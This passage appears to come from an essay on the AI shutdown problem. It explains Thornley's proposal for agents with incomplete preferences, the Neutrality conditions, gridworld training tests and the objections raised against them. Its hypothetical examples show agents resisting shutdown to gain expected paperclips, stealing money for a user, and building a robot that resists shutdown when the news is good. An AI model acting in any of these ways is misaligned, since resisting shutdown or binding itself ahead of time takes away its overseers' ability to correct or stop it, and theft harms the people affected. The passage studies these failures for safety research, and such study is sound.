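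To train this randomness, the designer gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes tests by Cullen and colleagues in gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game. The trained agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length and chose almost evenly among the lengths. The claim that such agents would leave their off switch alone is still theoretical, and *Towards shutdownable agents*, which reports follow-up training work, presents it that way.

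An agent that picked at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would not be safe. Thornley's answer is that a capable agent never faces that bare choice, because it gives every length some probability whatever it does. Suppose an agent wants only paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| | If shut down after one step | If shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
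|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. But for each possible length, allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip. A condition called *Neutrality* requires the agent to choose an option that is at least as good for every possible length and better for some. The agent therefore never gives up paperclips to make one length more likely than another.

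Thornley derives Neutrality from POST and other principles, including Negative Dominance. The derivation also assumes that an agent will not pay to shift probability between lotteries if it has no preference between them. In Thornley's example, a wheel selects your flavour at an ice cream shop. If you have no preference between any of the flavours, you will not bribe the owner to bias the wheel. A prospectist can reject this assumption. The committee refused the dollar at 60% because one member cared about the odds, and some completions of a torn person's preferences would likewise justify the bribe. Thornley can reply that agents can be trained to satisfy the assumption, whether or not everyone with incomplete preferences must satisfy it.

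*Neutrality+* extends the condition to cases where one option is better for some lengths of the agent's life and worse for others. Each option has an expected utility conditional on each length. The agent chooses the option for which the sum of these expected utilities is highest, without weighting them by how likely each length is.

We can apply this to the two boxes by letting A be a short life and B a long one. The dollar is certain to come with the sweetened box, but the length depends on the coin. Sorting the outcomes by length instead of by heads and tails gives:

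| | If the life is short | If the life is long |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | A+ | B+ |
| Plain box | A | B |

This is the table for one closed box, in which the dollar strictly dominates. The agent must therefore take the sweetened box at any odds, so long as both lengths are possible with either box. Neither of Hare's theories requires this. Prospectism would let the agent refuse whenever the coin was biased, because no bonus can close the gap between the lengths and some completion of the agent's preferences puts either length far enough ahead to outweigh the dollar. Deferentialism would let it refuse at any odds. If the coin were certain to land heads, the agent would be choosing between a short life with a dollar and a long life without one, and it would pick at random. Its behaviour therefore changes abruptly when a tiny probability becomes zero. Thornley argues that competent agents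 never rule out a length completely, since no evidence could then change their minds.

So, in use, the agent has complete preferences over the options it actually faces. The gaps in its preferences matter in training, where they make it ignore the odds of each length. This weakens the worry about contracts. Wentworth suggests viewing Thornley's agent as a committee with one member for each shutdown time. If each member wanted its own time to come about, the members could trade over the button. Under Neutrality+, a member in effect cares only about how well things go if its time comes about, so it has no reason to trade to make that time more likely.

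Ignoring the odds of shutdown has a drawback. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running afterwards, it will earn another $100. Early shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works honestly. But whether shutdown comes early or late, stealing brings in a dollar more, so the agent steals. Thornley points out that we can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

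Precommitment poses a subtler problem, because an agent can change what the length of its life indicates about its prospects. Suppose it has $2 and will soon learn whether it stands to make another $3. If the news is good, it will probably be shut down before it can collect. It could build a robot now that will resist shutdown only if the news is good. More of the good-news cases would then be long lives, which would raise the average payoff for a long life from $2.50 to about $3.33, while the average for a short life would stay at $2. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to build the robot, although the agent would not pay to resist shutdown once it had heard the news. Like the committee before the toss, it gains by committing itself to something it would later refuse to do.

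Thornley replies that binding oneself takes resources. If the robot costs a dollar, both averages are lower with it than without it, so the agent doesn't buy it. But on the same figures, Neutrality+ would favour the robot at any price below about 42 cents, so Thornley also relies on people noticing when an agent binds itself. An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down will bind itself in whichever way uses the fewest resources, and it will not use more to hide what it is doing merely to avoid an early shutdown.
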